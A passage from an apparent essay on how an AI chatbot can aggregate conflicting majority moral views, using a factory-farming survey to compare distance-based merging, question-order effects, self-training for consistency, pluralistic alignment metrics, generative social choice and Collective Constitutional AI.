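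Distance-based merging comes from computer science, where researchers needed to combine conflicting databases and sensor readings. It compares each consistent set of answers with every respondent's answers, counts the disagreements and picks the set with the fewest. For 100 respondents in the farming survey, the counts are:

| Candidate set | Disagreements on p | On r | On q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
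| p, r, q | 33 | 33 | 66 | 132 |
| p, not-r, not-q | 33 | 67 | 34 | 134 |
| not-p, r, not-q | 67 | 33 | 34 | 134 |
| p, not-r, q | 33 | 67 | 66 | 166 |
| not-p, r, q | 67 | 33 | 66 | 166 |
| not-p, not-r, not-q | 67 | 67 | 34 | 168 |
| not-p, not-r, q | 67 | 67 | 66 | 200 |

The majority's own set (p, r and not-q) would have only 100 disagreements, but it is inconsistent, so the method picks p, r and q. The shopper gets the same answer as under the premise-based procedure.

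Here this method picks the largest group's view rather than a compromise. Each of the top three rows is the view of one group of respondents, and any two of these groups differ on exactly two questions, so the total for each view is twice the number of people who don't hold it. The winning view has 34% support, one point more than each of the other two, and in a survey of 1,000 people that lead could easily be due to chance. If the three groups were the same size, their views would tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* reports the same three-way tie for the contract case with three judges, and says the method then needs a tie-breaking rule.

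The encyclopedia also describes a version that minimises the disagreement of the least satisfied person instead of the total disagreement. In the farming example this produces a four-way tie, because four candidate sets differ from each respondent on at most two questions. One of the four is the set in the bottom row, which nobody holds.

The totals also depend on how the survey divides up its questions. Suppose it had asked about factory-farmed chickens and factory-farmed pigs separately, and everyone had given both the answer they gave about factory farming in general. Accepting everything would now produce 198 disagreements, while accepting only p, or only r, would produce 168. The method's result would change to factory farming not being wrong, although nobody had changed their mind. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, argue that a group's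 judgments should not depend on the choice between equivalent ways of framing the problem.

### Why the choice of method is partly a moral choice

Each of these methods overrides a majority or leaves a question unanswered, as the impossibility theorem would lead one to expect. The premise-based procedure also requires someone to decide which answers are the premises. Any two of the majority's answers could be:

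| Answers kept | Answer derived | Respondents who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| p and r | Factory farming is wrong | 66% |
| p and not-q | Factory farming doesn't cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit | 67% |
| r and not-q | Causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit isn't wrong | 67% |

The middle option can be reasonable, though it looks like wishful thinking because public approval of factory farming is no evidence about what chickens feel. But r also includes the claim that cheap food is only a minor benefit, and someone who is sure that factory farming is acceptable might reasonably conclude that cheap food matters more than she had thought. The bottom option revises a principle to fit a judgment about a case, which can also be reasonable for someone who is surer of the case than of the principle. Whether to trust the principle or the case is a moral question that a difference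 between 67% and 66% can't settle.

One argument for starting from p and r is that it may be more accurate. If both premises are true and each person is independently 60% likely to be right about each, a large group will accept both premises but reject the conclusion, as List's calculations showed. The premise-based procedure then gets q right, unlike the conclusion-based one. But the farming respondents don't fit these assumptions. If 67% were independently right about each premise, about 11% would reject both, and nobody in the survey does.

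People's preferences between the procedures seem to depend on the result. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed 260 people seven evaluators' opinions of an employee. Four evaluators thought he was competent and four thought he was motivated, but only two thought he was both. Overall, 61% of participants judged him "competent and motivated", the verdict implied by separate votes on the two qualities. When the same votes were about whether he was "incompetent" and "unmotivated", only 45% followed the separate votes. A second experiment, which used "or" instead of "and" with 244 other people, found a similar shift. In all four conditions, between 55% and 61% chose the verdict kinder to the employee. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed.

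### The order in which questions are settled

A chatbot that remembers its earlier answers could stay consistent by letting them constrain later ones. List (2002) studied this approach under the name "priority to the past" in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. An agent considers propositions one at a time. If its earlier answers imply an answer to the current one, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, it follows its initial inclination.

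If the chatbot shares the farming majority's inclinations, it gives the unpopular answer to whichever question comes last. The shopper who asks about p on Monday, r on Tuesday and q on Wednesday will hear that factory farming is wrong. Her neighbour, who asks about q first, then p, then r, will hear that factory farming isn't wrong and that it doesn't cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit. Each gets a consistent set of answers, but the sets differ only because the questions came in a different order.

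A user can therefore steer the chatbot by choosing when to ask about q. The chatbot answers that factory farming is wrong if the user asks about q last, and that it isn't wrong if the user asks about q any earlier. List compares this to rhetoric, which can change someone's beliefs without giving them new information. He proved that an agent's answer to some question can depend on the order of questions if and only if its initial attitudes violate a strong form of consistency. He also proved that a group can't avoid all dependence on order if it must reach complete judgments, treat its members equally and accept any combination of their views.

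The opposite rule, which List mentions but doesn't analyse, gives priority to the current judgment. On Wednesday the chatbot would keep its rejection of q and withdraw its earlier answer about p or r. This could be awkward for a shopper who had already acted on Monday's answer.

A developer could fix the order in advance so that users can't exploit it. List allows for this, since his sequence can represent importance rather than time, as when constitutional principles take precedence over ordinary laws. Everyone would then get the same answers, but the developer would have decided which majority to overrule.

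### Training a model on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson tried to remove the contradictions from the models they had trained on texts by simulated authors. They took the idea from reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

In each round of self-training, the model received 200 prompts made from claims it strongly believed and wrote five continuations of each. The procedure kept well-formed sentences from the highest-scoring texts, hid the word "taller" or "shorter" in each, and trained the model to fill in the missing words. A run lasted 600 rounds, and Betz and Richardson never instructed the model to be consistent.

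The method relies on the model having learned to argue. A model that has just written "1 is taller than 2" and "2 is taller than 3" tends to continue with "1 is taller than 3", even if it previously assigned that sentence a low probability. Training on the sentence then raises that probability.

Some models were trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed strongly and wrote only about players close together in their rankings. Self-training cut these models' share of inconsistent sets from roughly 15% to under 4%, while extra training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement. Models that started out overconfident became much less confident at first, but their confidence then gradually rose again, so the improvement didn't come simply from becoming unsure of everything.

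The revised beliefs probably no longer represent the authors. The models' initial beliefs had matched the authors' votes fairly well on sentences that most authors could write about. The revised beliefs moved away from these, and they moved furthest in the models that had contradicted themselves most. Some models also ended up more confident than the votes warranted. Betz and Richardson suggest that this need not be an error, because a model that has thought its beliefs through may be entitled to firmer ones. That could be a good defence of an advisor, but a pollster who adjusted survey results in the same way would be misreporting them. The revised beliefs are closer to what List called the views a group might rationally endorse if it were an agent.

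The experiment also couldn't show whether the revised beliefs were more accurate. The simulated authors had no true ranking to get right or wrong, though Betz and Richardson say future experiments could add one. In the farming example, accepting all three claims, accepting only p and accepting only r are all consistent, but at most one of these positions is correct. The earlier accuracy calculation showed that removing a contradiction can leave an advisor with fewer right answers on average.

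Chance might also affect which beliefs a model ends up with. Betz and Richardson ran the procedure four times on each model, but they plot average trajectories, which can't show whether the four runs reached the same beliefs. If they didn't, the claims a model gave up would have depended on chance.

### Answers that keep the disagreement visible

The chatbot could instead report the share of people who hold each view: "In this survey, 67% of people think it's wrong to cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit, and 67% think factory farming does that. But 66% don't think factory farming is wrong. Those three views can't all be right, and only 34% of people hold both of the first two." This overrides nobody and warns the shopper that the majority views conflict, as the argument from advice requires, but it still doesn't tell her what to buy.

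Or the chatbot could ask about her own views: "If it's wrong to cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit, and factory farming does that, then factory farming is wrong. Do you accept both premises?" If she does but still thinks factory farming is fine, it can ask which of the three claims she is least sure of. It shouldn't begin by asking what she would give up, because nobody in the survey holds all three majority views, and she may not either. The chatbot can safely assert the "if" sentence itself, since every respondent's answers are compatible with it.

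Another option is to describe several positions, each of them consistent:

- About a third of people think that causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong, that factory farming does this, and that factory farming is therefore wrong.
- Another third accept the principle but don't think factory farming violates it, perhaps because cheap food is more than a minor benefit.
- The remaining third agree that factory farming causes serious pain for a minor benefit, but don't think that makes it wrong.

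Taylor Sorensen and colleagues named several such aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model is "Overton pluralistic" if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, as the list above tries to do. It is "steerable" if it can answer from a perspective the user chooses, such as that of people who accept only p. It is "distributional" if it gives each answer in the same proportion as a population does, like the sampling chatbot that answers as a randomly chosen respondent.

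*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this field, proposes two measures for Overton pluralism. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model's answer includes, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that people hold. A chatbot that listed all eight combinations of answers to p, r and q would have a coverage of 100% but a validity of 37.5%, because the farming respondents hold only three of them.

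These measures work for the farming example only if each "view" is a position on p, r and q together. If the chatbot instead listed the case for and against each one separately, it would score 100% on both measures, because all six opinions have real supporters. But the shopper could then pick the most popular opinion on each question and end up with the majority's contradiction.

Such answers are also hard to test. OP-Bench, a benchmark with 60 questions, has a judge model estimate how well an answer would represent each of many users. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the original instructions often favoured answers that took one side, because they told the judge to assess whether the entire response expressed the user's view. Some of the researchers' models had learned to give several perspectives, so the researchers told the judge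 to check instead whether the response contained at least one perspective that matched the user's. This suits their purpose, but it rewards coverage without checking validity, so a response that listed every conceivable opinion could do well. The two sets of instructions also measure different things, since a user may find her view in a list and still not feel that the answer as a whole represents her.

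### Choosing statements that represent a population

Generative social choice is a more systematic way to decide which positions to present. Fish and colleagues, who invented it, used a language model to write statements and predict how much each participant would agree with them. In a pilot with hundreds of participants, their method produced five statements to represent Americans' views on how much chatbots should adapt to individual users.

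Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to handle a limit on total length and imperfect predictions. They divide the available words equally among participants. The algorithm looks for a statement with many strong supporters, adds it if their combined shares cover its length, and removes as many of those supporters as are needed to cover it. It repeats this with the remaining participants, gradually accepting weaker support. With 100 farming respondents and 100 words, for example, the people who accept all three claims could add up to 34 words, and each of the other groups could add up to 33.

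An advisor can give each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Boehmer and colleagues point out that if nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite, giving both the same space would mislead readers. Their rule gives the majority opinion 90% of the words. They tested a version built on GPT-4o on four datasets, drawn from drug reviews and an online discussion of city improvements, and it beat four simpler methods on both user satisfaction and proportionality.

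The statements may conflict, which is intended when each represents different people. But the method could reproduce the discursive dilemma. Two thirds of the farming respondents would approve a short statement of p, two thirds a short statement of r, and nearly two thirds a short statement of not-q. An algorithm that selects popular statements might choose all three, and a reader could mistake them for a single point of view. To prevent this, a designer could require every statement to address all three questions, so that consistent people would approve only consistent statements.

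Other researchers look for one statement that everyone can accept. *Deliberative Machines*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, develops ways to write such statements with special attention to the least satisfied participant. In the farming example, every respondent could accept "Either it's wrong to cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit, or factory farming does this, or both," but that would hardly help the shopper. Every respondent could also accept that p and r together imply q, which is more useful because it shows her what the disagreement is about.

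### Collective Constitutional AI

A company that wants one set of principles for its model can't give each group its own statement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to write such principles with the public's help. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting "constitution".

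Moderators first removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that training couldn't implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying its estimated support in one group by its estimated support in the other. A rule with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged statements with nearly the same meaning.

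So the process handled conflict mainly by leaving out whatever divided the two groups. To reach 0.723, a rule needs the support of at least 72.3% of each group, which is above the two-thirds threshold from earlier. If everyone had voted consistently on every statement, no three of the chosen rules could have contradicted one another, though four could have, because the threshold for four is 75%. But each person voted on only about 34 statements, so the organisers had to estimate support from partial data.

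None of the farming majority's views would have passed, since none has more than 67% support. The constitution would have included nothing about factory farming, but the model would still have answered questions about it, using whatever it had learned elsewhere.

Rules that are compatible in general can also conflict in specific cases. The organisers started the voting with example statements, including one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and one about protecting free speech even when the content might be offensive. A model could follow both most of the time, but a user who asked for a joke about a marginalised group might force it to choose. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving popular ones more weight in training. That would exclude fewer people's views, but it would leave more of these conflicts for the model to resolve.

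*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because either group can block a rule that the other likes. But a minority spread evenly across both groups has no such protection. A rule that 14% of each group opposes scores about 0.74 and passes.

The trained model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and these results don't show whether its answers were consistent with one another.

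### Are such answers evasive, or impossible to act on?

A shopper who hears that people disagree may feel that the chatbot is avoiding her question, and sometimes she will be right. If there is good evidence about how much pain the chickens are in, the chatbot should tell her what it shows, not how many people believe it. It also shouldn't present the step from p and r to q as a matter of opinion. The remaining disagreement is then a moral one, and the chatbot can still give a verdict if she wants one: "I'd say yes, because I accept both of those claims, but most people in the survey disagree." This combines the premise-based answer with an attributed report, so she knows which majority the chatbot has overruled.

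Long answers are also hard to use at a meat counter. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that more statements mean more work for the reader, which is one reason for their word limit. A question may be easier, since the shopper only has to decide whether she accepts p and r. She may be tempted to give up whichever claim lets her buy the £4 chicken, much as Bonnefon's participants favoured the procedure with the kinder result, but she will at least know which claim she has given up.

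A system that orders the food itself can't just list the diners' positions, because it has to buy something. If the canteen serves two dishes, the system can let the diners choose. It could also divide the order in proportion to their views, buying 34% free-range chicken at £9 a kilo and 66% factory-farmed chicken at £4, for an average of £5.70. The diners who accept q would still think that two thirds of the order was wrong, and the others might resent the extra cost. Dividing the order could be a consistent policy for a manager who wants to respect everyone's opinion, but a system instructed to buy nothing that is wrong to produce can't do this, because it needs an answer on q.

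The system can ask the manager to decide. If she doesn't reply before the order is due, it has to use one of the methods that restore consistency, or some other rule for choosing a supplier. It can then tell her which majority view it set aside, and order only a week's supply so that she can change the policy cheaply.
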